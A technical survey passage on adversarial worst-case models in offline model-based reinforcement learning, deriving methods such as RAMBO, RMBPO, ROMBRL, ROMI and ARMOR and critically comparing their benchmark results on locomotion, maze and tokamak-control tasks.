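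The remedy is to stop shrinking the radius before the set loses all the models that are at least as bad as the truth. This minimum radius should depend on how far the class is from P, which the data do not directly show. The average log-probability on held-out transitions shows which of two models fits better, but a low score could mean either a poor model or a very random environment, where even a perfect model would score badly. The minimum may also have to be very large in nearly deterministic environments. The earlier example of a 1 cm error with a predicted standard deviation of 1 mm would need about 50 nats, five times the radius that Chen and colleagues use.

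## Algorithms that approximate the worst-case model

The agent has to find the worst model within the uncertainty set's radius for each policy it considers, because the worst model changes whenever the policy does. For a single state-action pair, this takes a search over one number. No comparable method exists for a neural network under a single limit on its average divergence. The network's parameters jointly determine its predictions at every pair, so changing one prediction disturbs others. The policy's value is a complicated function of those parameters, with many local minima, and computing it for one setting of the parameters takes a full evaluation of the policy.

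Practical algorithms search only briefly for the worst-case model. Most alternate between a few gradient steps that change the model to lower the policy's value and a few that improve the policy. This search usually ends above the policy's true minimum value, so the resulting estimate may be too high. The algorithms differ mainly in how they compute the model's gradient steps and how they keep the model close to the data.

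### RAMBO's model gradient

Let P_φ(s′, r | s, a) be a network with parameters φ that predicts the next state and reward together, and let V(s′) be the policy's value from s′ onwards in that model. The value of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = E_{(s′,r)∼P_φ}[ r + γV(s′) ].

Changing φ alters this value by making some outcomes more or less likely, and by altering what happens after s′. Since ∇P_φ = P_φ ∇log P_φ, differentiating with respect to φ gives

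∇Q(s, a) = E[ (r + γV(s′)) ∇log P_φ(s′, r | s, a) + γ∇V(s′) ].

The last term is the same kind of gradient one step later. Substituting the equation into itself again and again turns it into a sum over all later steps:

∇J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁)) ∇log P_φ(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ) ],

where the average is over runs of the policy in the model. Rigter and colleagues call this the model gradient. A step against it makes outcomes that lead to high value less likely. It has the same form as the policy gradient, the standard formula for improving a policy from sampled runs, except that the model now plays the part of a policy whose "state" is the pair (s, a) and whose "action" is the outcome.

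Samples of this gradient can vary widely, so RAMBO subtracts Q(s, a) from r + γV(s′). The average stays the same because probabilities sum to 1, so ∇log P_φ averages to zero. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to outcomes worth 110 and 100, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of the better one. The true gradient is 2.5. Without the subtraction, a sample gives either 55 or −50. After subtracting the mean value of 105, both outcomes give 2.5. RAMBO takes V and Q from the agent's critic, which already estimates values for training the policy, so the adversary needs no separate value network.

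### From a limit to a fixed weight

Following the model gradient alone would make the model arbitrarily bad. Rigter and colleagues start from Uehara and Sun's total variation set, which limits the average squared distance from the maximum-likelihood model P̂ to ξ. The usual way to handle such a limit is to attach a price μ to it:

max_{μ ≥ 0} min_φ { J(φ) + μ( E_D[ TV(P̂, P_φ)² ] − ξ ) }.

An algorithm that held the limit would raise μ while the distance was too large and lower it otherwise. Rigter and colleagues keep μ fixed, because they found that a constant works well with little tuning. The term −μξ is then a constant, so ξ no longer affects the solution. Dividing by μ and writing λ = 1/μ moves the weight onto the value:

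min_φ { λJ(φ) + E_D[ TV(P̂, P_φ)² ] }.

Their last change replaces the squared distance with the ordinary loss for fitting a model, which gives

L(φ) = λJ(φ) − E_D[ log P_φ(s′, r | s, a) ].

This is simpler to compute, but it is no longer a relaxation of the total variation set. By the likelihood identity, the second term corresponds to a KL penalty with the fitted model as its first argument, at least in finite environments with unrestricted candidates.

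RAMBO does not enforce a radius. A model that exactly minimises L is the worst among models that fit the data at least as well, since a worse model with an equal or better fit would have a lower loss. The loss therefore corresponds to some radius, but that radius is known only after the model is trained, and it varies with the policy. Two policies can thus be evaluated over sets of different sizes, whereas the maximin guarantee relies on evaluating all policies over the same set.

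The loss also sets a different divergence at each state-action pair. If a pair makes up a share d of the simulated transitions and a share w of the data, then for small λ the divergence there is (d/w)² times λ² · Var_Q[v]/2, the value for a single pair. Like the averaged KL set, RAMBO is therefore most pessimistic about pairs that are rarer in the data than under the policy. At pairs outside the dataset, only the network's generalisation from nearby data and the limited number of gradient steps restrain the adversary.

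### The RAMBO training loop

The algorithm proceeds as follows.

1. Fit an ensemble of networks to the data by maximum likelihood. Each network predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next state and reward.
2. Starting from recorded states, run the current policy in the current model for a few steps. Store the simulated transitions and discard those from old iterations.
3. Update the critic and the policy on a mixture of recorded and simulated transitions. RAMBO uses soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied.
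4. Update the model by a gradient step on L. Recorded transitions supply the fitting term. Newly simulated transitions and the critic supply the adversarial term.
5. Return to step 2.

Pessimism builds up gradually in this loop. Training starts from the maximum-likelihood model, so the values are at first as optimistic as those of an agent without pessimism. Rigter and colleagues suggest that, in a problem with a one-dimensional state and action, this gradual increase kept the policy from settling early on a poor action.

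There is no proof that the loop converges. Each player treats the other as fixed during its own update, although both keep changing. Step 3 also uses some transitions generated by earlier versions of the model. Qiao and colleagues say that the model gradient moves the model towards regions where value drops steeply. They think this causes the exploding gradients they found at larger λ.

### RMBPO's separate adversary

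Herremans and colleagues separate the two roles that RAMBO combines in one network. Their algorithm, Robust Model-Based Policy Optimization (RMBPO), extends Janner and colleagues' method for agents that keep collecting real experience. It aims to learn a policy that still works if the environment changes after training.

RMBPO fits the learned model P̂ in the usual way and never trains it to be pessimistic. A second network, G, takes the state, the action, and the mean and variance that P̂ predicts, and outputs a modified mean and variance. Because G receives P̂'s prediction as input, it only has to learn the change. Both networks predict Gaussians with independent coordinates, so RMBPO can compute the KL divergence between them exactly.

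Herremans and colleagues train G to minimise

L(G) = E[ KL(G ‖ P̂) + λ (r + γV(s′)) log G(s′, r | s, a) ],

where λ is the adversarial weight, η in their notation. The algorithm treats r + γV(s′) as a fixed number when it differentiates, so the second term yields the model gradient without the subtraction of Q. The divergence is in the relative entropy direction, with the adversarial model first.

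Suppose G can shift only the mean of one coordinate, for which P̂ predicts a standard deviation of σ, and value rises by v for each unit of that coordinate. The best shift is −λvσ², which gives a KL divergence of λ²v²σ²/2 nats. With λ = 0.1, v = 5 and σ = 1, G shifts the prediction by 0.5 and the divergence is 0.125 nats. With σ = 0.1, the shift is only 0.005. G therefore changes predictions most where P̂ predicts a wide spread of outcomes and value depends strongly on which one occurs. Herremans and colleagues define their uncertainty set with a radius ε, but the algorithm never checks whether G stays within it, and only λ controls the divergence.

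Unlike RAMBO, RMBPO averages both terms of its loss over the pairs that the policy visits. The ratio d/w therefore drops out, and G is no more pessimistic about pairs that are rare in the data than about common ones. This matters little when the agent collects data with its own policy, because the agent can discover the model's errors by acting. In offline learning, the loss would lack RAMBO's main protection against poor coverage. If P̂ were confidently wrong about a pair, G would stay close to the wrong prediction.

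In each round, the algorithm trains P̂ and then G on all real transitions, each until it stops improving. The agent then acts in the environment. After each real step, it simulates short runs by passing every prediction through P̂ and then G, and it updates the policy with soft actor-critic on the simulated data. The algorithm trains one more network than the method of Janner and colleagues, and it runs that network at every simulated step.

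### ROMBRL's learned multiplier

Chen and colleagues keep the radius in the algorithm. Their method, ROMBRL, uses the averaged KL set from their theorem. Let θ now be the policy's parameters, and let D(φ) be the average of KL(P̂ ‖ P_φ) over the recorded state-action pairs. The Lagrangian is

L(θ, φ, μ) = J(θ, φ) + μ( D(φ) − ε ).

The model takes gradient steps that lower L, and the multiplier follows the rule

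μ ← max{ 0, μ + step size × (D(φ) − ε) }.

If the model moves too far from P̂, μ rises and penalizes further divergence more heavily. If the model is well inside the set, μ falls and the model can become more pessimistic. Chen and colleagues write λ for this multiplier, which weights the fit rather than the value. The rule enforces the limit only in the long run, so D(φ) can exceed ε at any point during training. Even so, ε now has its intended meaning, and rescaling the rewards changes μ instead of the radius.

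### The extra term in the policy gradient

ROMBRL also changes how the policy learns. Chen and colleagues treat training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy leads and the model follows, so a policy update should take into account that the model will respond to it. If φ\* is the model's best response, the value changes with θ both directly and through φ\*:

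dJ/dθ = ∇_θ J + (dφ\*/dθ)ᵀ ∇_φ J.

Alternating updates such as RAMBO's use only the first term. To find dφ\*/dθ, suppose for now that μ is fixed. At the best response ∇_φ L = 0, and this must remain true as θ changes, so

∇²_φθ L + ∇²_φ L · (dφ\*/dθ) = 0.

Solving for dφ\*/dθ and substituting gives the direction for the policy update:

∇_θ J − (∇²_φθ L)ᵀ (∇²_φ L)⁻¹ ∇_φ J.

In the extra term, the mixed derivative ∇²_φθ L measures how a change in the policy alters the gradient of L with respect to each model parameter. The inverse matrix converts this into a change in the model parameters, which is smaller for parameters whose changes are penalized more heavily. The gradient ∇_φ J then gives the effect of that change on the policy's value.

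In the full algorithm, μ responds to the policy as well. Write A for ∇²_φ L and b for ∇_φ D. The full version replaces A⁻¹ in the extra term with

H = A⁻¹ + μA⁻¹b S⁻¹ bᵀA⁻¹, where S = D(φ) − ε − μbᵀA⁻¹b.

If the model is on the boundary of the set, H removes the part of the model's response that would change the divergence, so the model moves only along the boundary.

A small example shows the effect. Let θ ≥ 0 be how heavily the policy relies on an uncertain part of the environment, and let φ be the model's error there, with

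J = 3θ − θ²/2 + θφ and D = φ²/2.

If μ is fixed at 1, the model's best response is φ = −θ. Alternating updates settle at θ = 1.5, while updates with the extra term settle at θ = 1 because that term accounts for the model becoming more pessimistic as θ grows. If the algorithm holds the limit at ε = 0.5, the worst model has φ = −1 for every positive θ, so the policy settles at θ = 2 with or without the extra term.

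The extra term disappears in the constrained case because, by the envelope theorem, the derivative of a minimum over a fixed set is the direct derivative ∇_θ J at the minimiser, provided the minimiser is unique. Moving slightly along the boundary from the worst model has no first-order effect on value. Substituting the exact worst model into the formula for H confirms that H∇_φ J is zero. For ROMBRL's stated objective, the extra term therefore matters only while the model is away from its best response. This is normal during training, so the term may well help, but the theory does not guarantee it.

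Convergence requires the model to learn much faster than the multiplier, and the multiplier much faster than the policy, so that the model stays close to its best response. The extra term shrinks as the model gets closer to that response. Under these conditions, with smooth functions and unbiased gradient estimates, a theorem on Stackelberg games guarantees that the fixed-multiplier version converges to a local equilibrium if it starts near enough to one. For the learned multiplier, Chen and colleagues combine this theorem with results on constrained optimisation. The guarantee for finite data requires the worst model in the whole set, but even at a local equilibrium, a distant model in the set may give the policy a much lower value.

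### Making the extra term affordable

The matrix A has a row and a column for every model parameter. For a network with 130,000 parameters, roughly the size of RAMBO's, A has 17 billion entries and takes up about 68 gigabytes at 32 bits per entry. Chen and colleagues approximate A from first derivatives and never store it.

The approximation replaces the second derivative ∇²log P_φ with

−∇log P_φ (∇log P_φ)ᵀ.

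The two matrices have the same average when outcomes are drawn from P_φ. That average is the negative of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to its parameters. In the KL part of A, however, the outcomes come from P̂, so the replacement is accurate only if P_φ stays close to P̂. A radius of 10 nats allows the two models to differ a great deal.

In the value part of A, rewards weight each outcome, so the two averages generally differ. Chen and colleagues argue that the resulting error involves only immediate rewards and is negligible if rewards are sparse. However, their proof takes the later rewards outside an average over next states, even though those rewards depend on the next state, so the error can be substantial even when rewards are sparse. These approximations affect only the extra term of the policy update, since the updates to the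 model and the multiplier use first derivatives.

The approximate matrix is a sum of a few products of sampled gradients. After adding a small multiple of the identity matrix so that an inverse exists, one can write it as cI + KRᵀ, where K and R have one column for each sampled term. The Woodbury identity then gives

(cI + KRᵀ)⁻¹ = (1/c) [ I − K (cI + RᵀK)⁻¹ Rᵀ ].

The matrix to invert on the right has one row per column of K. With 200 columns, it is 200 by 200 instead of 130,000 by 130,000. The algorithm needs the inverse only to multiply a few vectors, so it never forms the large matrix, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters. On one graphics processor, Chen and colleagues measured 31.85 milliseconds per training epoch for ROMBRL and 28.12 for RAMBO. The two used almost the same amount of memory.

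The tested version simulates short runs from recorded states and reuses each batch for several updates of the policy, the model and the multiplier. It ignores a sample once the updates have changed the probability of its action or outcome too much, a technique from the policy-learning algorithm PPO. This avoids training the policy on simulated data from outdated models, although the critic still uses older data. The convergence theorem does not cover these changes or the approximate second derivatives.

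### ROMI's worst nearby state

ROMI, the method of Qiao and colleagues, abandons the model gradient. It begins with a Wasserstein set of size ξ. According to their Proposition 4.1, the worst expected value over this set is

E_{s′∼P̂}[ min_{ŝ : d(ŝ, s′) ≤ ξ} V(ŝ) ],

where d(ŝ, s′) is the distance between two states. To compute it, draw a next state from the fitted model and replace it with the worst state within a distance ξ. A search over distributions becomes a search over nearby states.

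The proposition does not hold for the distance that Qiao and colleagues define, which measures how far probability moves on average. Suppose the fitted model predicts position 0 with certainty, positions below 1 are worth 10, and positions from 1 upwards are worth 0. With ξ = 0.5, every state within 0.5 of the prediction is worth 10, so the formula gives 10. But an adversary could leave half the probability at 0 and move the other half to 1. The average movement would be 0.5, which the set allows, and the expected value would be 5. The formula is correct for a stricter set in which no part of the probability moves further than ξ. ROMI's target therefore allows for small errors in every prediction, but not for a small probability of reaching a distant state with a much lower value.

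To turn the formula into a loss, ROMI perturbs each recorded next state at random to get N nearby states s̃₁, …, s̃_N, and compares the model's prediction with the worst of them:

L_value(φ) = E_D[ ( E_{ŝ∼P_φ(·|s,a)}[V(ŝ)] − minᵢ V(s̃ᵢ) )² ].

RAMBO's adversarial term always pushes the value down, however low it already is. ROMI's loss has a target, set lower or higher by ξ, and the gradient shrinks as the model's prediction approaches that target. Random sampling makes the target less pessimistic than the formula specifies, especially when the state has many coordinates. If value changes linearly and the algorithm draws ten points uniformly from a ball in 17 dimensions, the worst point lowers the value on average by only about a third of the largest possible reduction.

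Minimising L_value alone would constrain the value of the predicted state but not the state itself. The model could predict a completely wrong state that happened to have the right value, and the next simulated step would start from there. Qiao and colleagues therefore keep fitting the model to recorded transitions and use L_value only to decide how much each transition counts. A second network assigns a weight w_ν(s, a, s′) to each transition. The inner problem fits the model,

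φ\*(ν) = argmin_φ −E_D[ w_ν(s, a, s′) log P_φ(s′ | s, a) ],

and the outer problem chooses the weights,

min_ν L_value( φ\*(ν) ).

Solving the inner problem completely for every change in the transition weights would be too slow, so ROMI takes one gradient step on the model and then uses the chain rule to find how the weights affected that step. A transition gains weight if fitting it more closely would bring the model's values nearer to their pessimistic targets. (The ROMI paper prints the inner loss without its minus sign.)

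The model is still trained only on recorded outcomes. In a finite environment with unrestricted models, reweighting can only shift probability among the outcomes recorded for a state-action pair, much as in the relative entropy set. In continuous environments, most pairs occur only once, so pessimism has to come from how the network generalises between neighbouring pairs.

Two of the paper's theoretical results are weaker than they look. One is that ROMI's Q-values exceed the true ones by at most γe/(1 − γ), where e is the largest error in matching the pessimistic target. The proof treats the policy's value in the fitted model as its true value, so the result does not limit overestimation in the real environment. Even if the bound held there, an error of 0.1 at γ = 0.99 would allow an overestimate of 9.9.

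According to the other result, the squared gradients of both losses fall at a rate of 1/√K over K steps. The result requires step sizes of at least c₂/√K and at most c₁/K, for constants c₁ and c₂, which is impossible once √K exceeds c₁/c₂, so it does not establish convergence over long training. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the nested optimisation takes more computation than RAMBO's training and that ξ has to be set beforehand.

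### Reference policies and ranked models

ARMOR, from Bhardwaj and colleagues, lowers the policy's value relative to that of a reference policy. It trains a model M and a value function f together to minimise

E[ f(s, π) − f(s, π_ref) ] + β( B(f, M) + λ · fitting loss of M ),

while the policy learns to raise the first term. B(f, M) is the Bellman error, the average squared difference between f(s, a) and r + γf(s′, π) on transitions from M. The first term pushes f to rate the policy below the reference. The Bellman error then pushes M towards outcomes that agree with those ratings, and the fitting loss keeps M close to the data. Here λ is on the fit. If it is zero, M can agree with any f, and the policy simply learns to imitate the reference.

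A five-cell example shows how ARMOR differs from ordinary maximin. The data contain only moves to the left, which end at a reward of 0.1. The reference policy always moves right, where the real reward is 1. An ordinary maximin policy goes left, because some model consistent with the data has no reward on the right. ARMOR's adversary instead picks a model with the right-hand reward, because that model maximizes the reference's advantage over a policy that goes left. The learned policy must therefore also go right to avoid doing worse than the reference.

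ARMOR uses one model instead of an ensemble and simulates both the learned policy and the reference policy for whole episodes. The adversary's step size is a thousand times the policy's. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that the guarantee of never doing worse than the reference policy fails if the adversary is far from solving its minimisation problem.

Guo, Shao and Geng (2022), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, need no gradient search for a bad model. They start from a belief, a probability distribution over transition models. In their experiments, the belief gives equal weight to each network in an ensemble. At every simulated step, the algorithm draws N models, ranks them by the expected value of the next state, and uses the kth lowest:

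Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ kth lowest of E_{s′∼Pᵢ}[V(s′)], i = 1, …, N ].

They use N = 10 and k = 2. If the values under different models follow a normal distribution, the second lowest of ten is on average 1.0 standard deviation below the mean, and the lowest is 1.54 below it. Pessimism increases with N and decreases with k. Setting both to 1 gives an ordinary average over models. As N grows with k/N held constant, the method approaches a worst case over all but a fixed fraction of the models.

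Guo and colleagues prove that repeating this update for a fixed policy converges, and that the result equals the policy's value under a reweighted belief. A model whose value lies at quantile F of the belief receives a weight proportional to

F^(k−1) (1 − F)^(N−k),

which for their settings is largest at the 11th percentile. Because the method ranks models separately at every step, it avoids the coupling between pairs that makes averaged KL sets hard to handle. Its protection depends on disagreement within the ensemble, however. If all the networks make the same error, the kth lowest value contains that error too.

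In the table, "fitted first" means KL(P̂ ‖ P′), with P′ the adversarial model, and "fitted second" means the reverse.

| Method | Set or penalty | KL direction | How the limit is held | Convergence claim | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMBO | Log-likelihood penalty | Fitted first, through the likelihood | Fixed weight λ, no radius | None | Adversarial gradient steps on the model |
| RMBPO | KL penalty on a second network | Fitted second | Fixed weight λ, radius never checked | None | One more network to train and run |
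| ROMBRL | Averaged KL set | Fitted first | Learned multiplier, radius ε | Local, for the idealised algorithm | About 13% more time per epoch than RAMBO |
| ROMI | Wasserstein set, as a target value | None | Size ξ of the neighbourhood | Rate of 1/√K, under conditions that fail for large K | Weighting network and nested optimisation |
| ARMOR | Likelihood set, relaxed to a penalty | Fitted first, through the likelihood | Fixed weights β and λ | None for the practical algorithm | Whole-episode simulations of two policies |
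| Pessimism-modulated belief | kth lowest of N sampled models | None | Choice of N and k | Exact evaluation of a fixed policy converges | N model predictions per simulated step |

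## Benchmark results in unchanged and altered environments

The guarantees do not cover the practical algorithms, so the case for using these algorithms rests on experiments. Researchers usually train a policy on a public dataset from a simulator, run it in the same simulator and measure its return. In other experiments, they alter the simulator before the test, for instance by adding noise or making a robot heavier.

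### The datasets and the score

Most of this work uses D4RL, a collection of datasets from 2020. Its locomotion data come from the physics simulator MuJoCo, in which three robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D) earn reward for moving forward. Each robot has four datasets. The random dataset comes from a policy that acts at random, and the medium dataset comes from a partly trained policy. Medium-replay contains the experience an agent gathered while training to that level, and medium-expert combines equal amounts of medium and expert data.

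The normalised score of a policy π is

100 × ( J(π) − J_random ) / ( J_expert − J_random ),

where J is the undiscounted return, averaged over test episodes. A random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, and a policy that beats the expert scores above 100. Papers often add up the twelve locomotion scores, so expert performance everywhere would total 1,200.

D4RL also includes AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot must walk through a maze and receives a reward only at the goal. The score is the percentage of successful episodes, so the maximum total across the six datasets is 600. NeoRL, a later benchmark, uses the same three locomotion robots, but its data comes from more cautious policies of low, medium and high quality. The data therefore covers a narrower range of behavior, as it would in a real system whose operators avoid risky experiments.

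MuJoCo's dynamics are deterministic, so a learned model's errors in D4RL come from poor fit and missing data, never from random outcomes that the dataset missed. D4RL therefore doesn't test one of the main differences between the likelihood and relative entropy sets, which is how they treat such outcomes.

### RAMBO in 2022

Rigter and colleagues introduced RAMBO in 2022 and reported a locomotion total of 826.2, the highest in their comparison. MOReL, which penalises the reward where its learned model is uncertain, came second with 773.0. RAMBO led because of its results on the medium and medium-replay datasets, where it scored 507.8 out of 600. The next best score on those datasets was 431.7, from CQL, which learns values without a model of the environment. On medium-expert data, CQL scored 307.0 to RAMBO's 245.3. Rigter and colleagues consider this weakness less serious because imitating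 the best tenth of the trajectories works better than offline reinforcement learning on such data.

They trained five policies per dataset, each from a different random seed. The total has a standard deviation of 33.8 across seeds, which implies a standard error of about 15, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a lead of 53. But they also tried three settings on each dataset and reported whichever did best in the simulator. MOReL's developers tuned in the environment too, so the comparison is fair in that respect. Someone with only a dataset should expect a total closer to 785.5, which RAMBO reached when an offline rule chose the settings. This is 12.5 points above MOReL, with a standard error of about 18. Running more seeds would have required much more computation, since the main evaluation already took about 150 GPU-days.

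RAMBO did poorly on AntMaze, scoring 67.0 out of 600, against 378.0 for the model-free method IQL and 120.0 for plain imitation of the recorded actions. Three of the other model-based methods scored zero in every maze. Rigter and colleagues suggest that model-based agents may be too aggressive and collide with walls. If the learned model let the robot pass through those walls, this would be a direct case of model exploitation that RAMBO's adversarial training would have failed to prevent. Rigter and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the task is also hard because the reward arrives only at the goal.

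### ROMI and ROMBRL in unchanged environments

In 2026, Qiao and colleagues compared ROMI, which trains its model towards the value of the worst nearby state, with six other methods, training all seven for a million steps. ROMI's total locomotion score was 953.5, compared with 927.5 for Count-MORL, 857.7 for MOBILE and 804.1 for RAMBO. Count-MORL and MOBILE are model-based methods that rely on uncertainty estimates and do not search for a worst-case model. ROMI beat RAMBO on eleven of the twelve datasets and tied on the other. The largest part of its gain over RAMBO, 61 points, came from the medium-expert data, where RAMBO had been weak.

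The comparison favours ROMI in a few ways. Qiao and colleagues tried four neighbourhood sizes and two rollout lengths on each task and kept the best-performing combination. If all eight combinations were equally good, picking the highest average of five runs would inflate the total score by about 20 points, judging by the reported spread between runs. They also give ROMI the true reward function, whereas RAMBO as published has to learn it, and ROMI takes about a quarter more time per epoch. These differences are unlikely to account for ROMI's 149-point lead over RAMBO, but its 26-point lead over Count-MORL is much less secure.

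On NeoRL, ROMI scored 472.2 to RAMBO's 382.8 and beat RAMBO on all nine datasets. CQL, a model-free method from 2020, came closest to ROMI with 466.3. By the same calculation, choosing settings could have inflated ROMI's score by about 16 points here, which is more than its 5.9-point lead over CQL, so these data do not establish that ROMI is better than CQL.

ROMI's AntMaze total was 186.5, although its six printed scores add up to 190.9. RAMBO scored 94.6 in the same comparison, about half ROMI's total. The comparison includes only model-based methods. IQL, a model-free method, scored 378.0 in 2022 on the same version of the datasets, about twice ROMI's total.

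Chen and colleagues report that ROMBRL averaged 92.8 over nine locomotion datasets, excluding the random data, against 95.9 for MOBILE, 93.0 for the model-free method EDAC and 82.7 for RAMBO. They regard the small deficit against MOBILE as an expected consequence of optimising for the worst case. ROMBRL used the same radius on every dataset, so its scores did not benefit from tuning the radius for each task.

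### The same methods in different papers

Some of these papers report scores for the same methods, which shows how much a method's score depends on the paper reporting it. The table gives averages over the nine locomotion datasets without random data. The last column gives results with noise, from an experiment described below.

| Method | Rigter and colleagues | Qiao and colleagues | Chen and colleagues, unchanged | Chen and colleagues, 5% noise |
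|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMBO | 83.7 | 83.4 | 82.7 | 66.0 |
| ROMI | – | 95.7 | – | – |
| ROMBRL | – | – | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| MOBILE | – | 85.1 | 95.9 | 85.3 |
| Count-MORL | – | 93.4 | – | – |
| MOPO | 41.1 | 78.3 | – | – |
| COMBO | 78.4 | – | 89.3 | 72.2 |
| CQL | 82.1 | 75.4 | 80.4 | 77.5 |
| IQL | 77.0 | 76.0 | – | – |
| EDAC | – | – | 93.0 | 68.3 |

The reported locomotion total for MOPO, an early method that penalises uncertainty, nearly doubles from one paper to another. Rigter and colleagues copied MOPO's results from a third paper, where it scored 3.3 on Hopper's medium-expert data. Qiao and colleagues later ran MOPO themselves and got 84.5 on the same data. RAMBO's locomotion total was twice MOPO's in the first comparison but only 4% higher in the second.

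MOBILE's two scores in the unchanged environment differ by almost eleven points. Chen and colleagues took their score from a public repository, OfflineRL-Kit, which trains for three million steps by default. Qiao and colleagues trained every method for one million. MOBILE's score in the repository matches ROMI's, so ROMI may learn faster than MOBILE without ending up with a better policy.

RAMBO's average score was similar in its own paper and in the rerun, but its scores on some datasets differed widely. On Hopper, its score fell from 96.6 to 77.2 with medium-replay data and rose from 83.3 to 99.7 with medium-expert data. The rerun used half as many policy updates. RAMBO's total across the twelve datasets fell by 22 points, nearly all of it on the random data.

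Five methods in the table have a best score between 92.8 and 95.9, close to expert level. Two of the five, ROMI and ROMBRL, train an adversarial model. The differences among the five are smaller than the effect of training MOBILE for longer, so scores on the locomotion datasets can no longer be used to rank them. The scores do support the conclusion that the newer adversarial methods improve on RAMBO by roughly ten points.

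### Noise on the state changes

Chen and colleagues also tested policies in a noisy version of MuJoCo. If one coordinate of the robot's state would normally change by Δ in a step, the noisy version changes it by

Δ(1 + 0.05z),

where z is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. A joint that turns by 0.1 radians gets an error of about 0.005 radians, and a joint at rest gets none. The noise was absent from the training data.

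ROMBRL averaged 93.4 over the nine datasets, slightly more than it did without noise. MOBILE averaged 85.3, RORL, a model-free method for robust offline learning, averaged 78.7, and RAMBO averaged 66.0. When the random datasets are included, ROMBRL came first on seven of the twelve datasets and second on four.

Chen and colleagues report performance falls of 11.1% for MOBILE, 20.2% for RAMBO and 26.6% for EDAC. But they trained the policies for the noisy scores themselves and took the baselines' noiseless scores from the repository, so the falls combine the effect of noise with any difference between the two sets of training runs. For example, MOBILE's noisy score of 85.3 is almost the same as the 85.1 that Qiao and colleagues measured without noise. The estimated effect of noise on MOBILE is therefore either a loss of eleven points or almost no change, depending on which noiseless score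 is used.

Most of RAMBO's loss under noise comes from two datasets, so the loss is less solid than its matching noiseless averages in all three papers suggest. With noise, RAMBO scored 13.7 on Walker2D's medium data and 19.5 on its medium-expert data, compared with 83.9 and 73.7 without noise in the rerun by Qiao and colleagues. On Walker2D's medium-replay data, it scored 80.9 with noise and 81.2 without. The noise may make only certain policies fall, or some training runs may have failed before noise was added. RAMBO's training is erratic on this robot. In its own paper, one setting averaged 31.7 on the medium-expert data with a standard deviation of 49.8. Testing each trained policy with and without noise would distinguish between the two explanations.

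A single failed run can also change an average substantially when there are few runs. The captions of the result tables give three seeds, although the appendix gives five. On Hopper's medium-expert data, MOBILE averaged 79.6 with a standard deviation of 45.5, which is consistent with two runs near 106 and one near 27. In that case, a third run as good as the other two would have raised MOBILE's average across the nine datasets by three points, more than a third of the gap to ROMBRL.

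A further test on Hopper doubled the noise to 10%. None of ROMBRL's four scores fell, and three rose slightly. RORL's score on the medium data also rose, from 100.1 to 104.7, just behind ROMBRL's 105.0. Noise of this size evidently does little harm to a good Hopper policy, so it is harder to attribute large differences between methods on this robot to robustness. The test also compared ROMBRL with only one other method per dataset, the one that had come second at 5% noise.

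ROMBRL learned good policies on nearly every dataset, using a single radius and with little variation between seeds. This is useful evidence that it trains reliably. It is less clear how much the adversarial model contributed to its robustness to the noise.

### Fusion control in a learned simulator

Chen and colleagues' other test is based on a tokamak, a device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields to produce nuclear fusion. The task is to make the plasma's rotation, density or β_N follow a target over time. β_N is a normalised ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure that indicates how economically the reactor runs.

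The tokamak experiments took place entirely in simulation. The simulator is an ensemble of neural networks that an earlier project trained on operating data from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. Chen and colleagues replayed recorded control sequences through these networks to generate 111,305 transitions, trained every method on them, and then tested the policies in a noisy version of the same networks. The policy controls five actuators, including the heating power and the magnetic field, while the other actuators follow recordings. The targets come from nine real plasma discharges that are not in the dataset and average 251 steps.

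The score is minus the squared tracking error, summed over an episode, so values closer to zero are better.

| Target | ROMBRL | Best other method | MOBILE | RAMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β_N | −70.9 | −63.4 (EDAC) | −133.9 | −121.1 |
| Density | −60.0 | −67.0 (COMBO) | −75.0 | −81.3 |
| Rotation | −10.6 | −39.2 (CQL) | −257.6 | −300.3 |
| Average | −47.1 | −68.3 (CQL) | −155.5 | −167.6 |

This environment is random by design, so it tests a condition that D4RL leaves out. Every method used its settings for Walker2D's medium-expert data and was not tuned for these tasks, which also avoids choosing settings by their test scores. That choice was unlucky for RAMBO, which had scored only 19.5 on that dataset in Chen and colleagues' noisy test. It does not explain MOBILE's poor result, since MOBILE had scored 113.7 there.

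Rotation accounts for about 80% of ROMBRL's average lead over RAMBO, and RAMBO's rotation score has a standard deviation of 260.5 across runs. Chen and colleagues measure the lead by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by their typical standard deviation, and treat values of 2 or more as statistically significant. The lead over RAMBO has a d of 1.9. Whether a d of 2 is significant depends on the number of runs. In a standard t-test, it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01 with five runs per method and about 0.07 with three.

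A learned simulator is an acceptable ground truth for comparing how well methods learn from this dataset, because the same networks generated the data and evaluate the policies. The results are much weaker evidence about fusion. The networks predict recorded discharges accurately, according to the researchers who trained them, but a policy trained to minimise tracking error may take the plasma into conditions absent from the DIII-D recordings. A policy could score well there by exploiting the networks' errors, and the test would count this as success, even though pessimistic methods are meant to prevent that kind of exploitation.

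The plasma simulator may also be unusually easy to model. Neural networks generate its data, and ROMBRL fits another neural network to that data, so its model class is more likely to contain a close match to the true dynamics than it would be with real plasma.

### Changed masses, friction and action noise

RMBPO uses a second network to modify the predictions of an ordinary learned model. Herremans and colleagues trained an RMBPO agent in the normal simulator, then tested it in simulators with altered physics. They changed the mass of an inverted pendulum, and the torso mass and friction of Hopper and Walker2D. In a separate test, they scaled the random noise on the agent's actions up or down.

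RMBPO extends Janner and colleagues' MBPO. It had a higher average return than MBPO in most of the altered simulators, and the lower end of its confidence interval was usually higher too. It was also more robust to changes in the action noise. These results appear in plots, without a table of scores. Since the two methods differ only in the adversarial network, comparing them isolates that network's contribution better than any comparison between separately developed algorithms.

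In Hopper, the adversarial network increased the predicted angular velocity of the torso, which makes the robot more likely to fall, and reduced the predicted angular velocities of the thigh and leg, which the robot uses to steer itself. It also lowered the predicted forward speed, for which the robot is rewarded. A heavier torso or a slippery floor could plausibly make control harder in similar ways, which may be why the training also helped under those changes.

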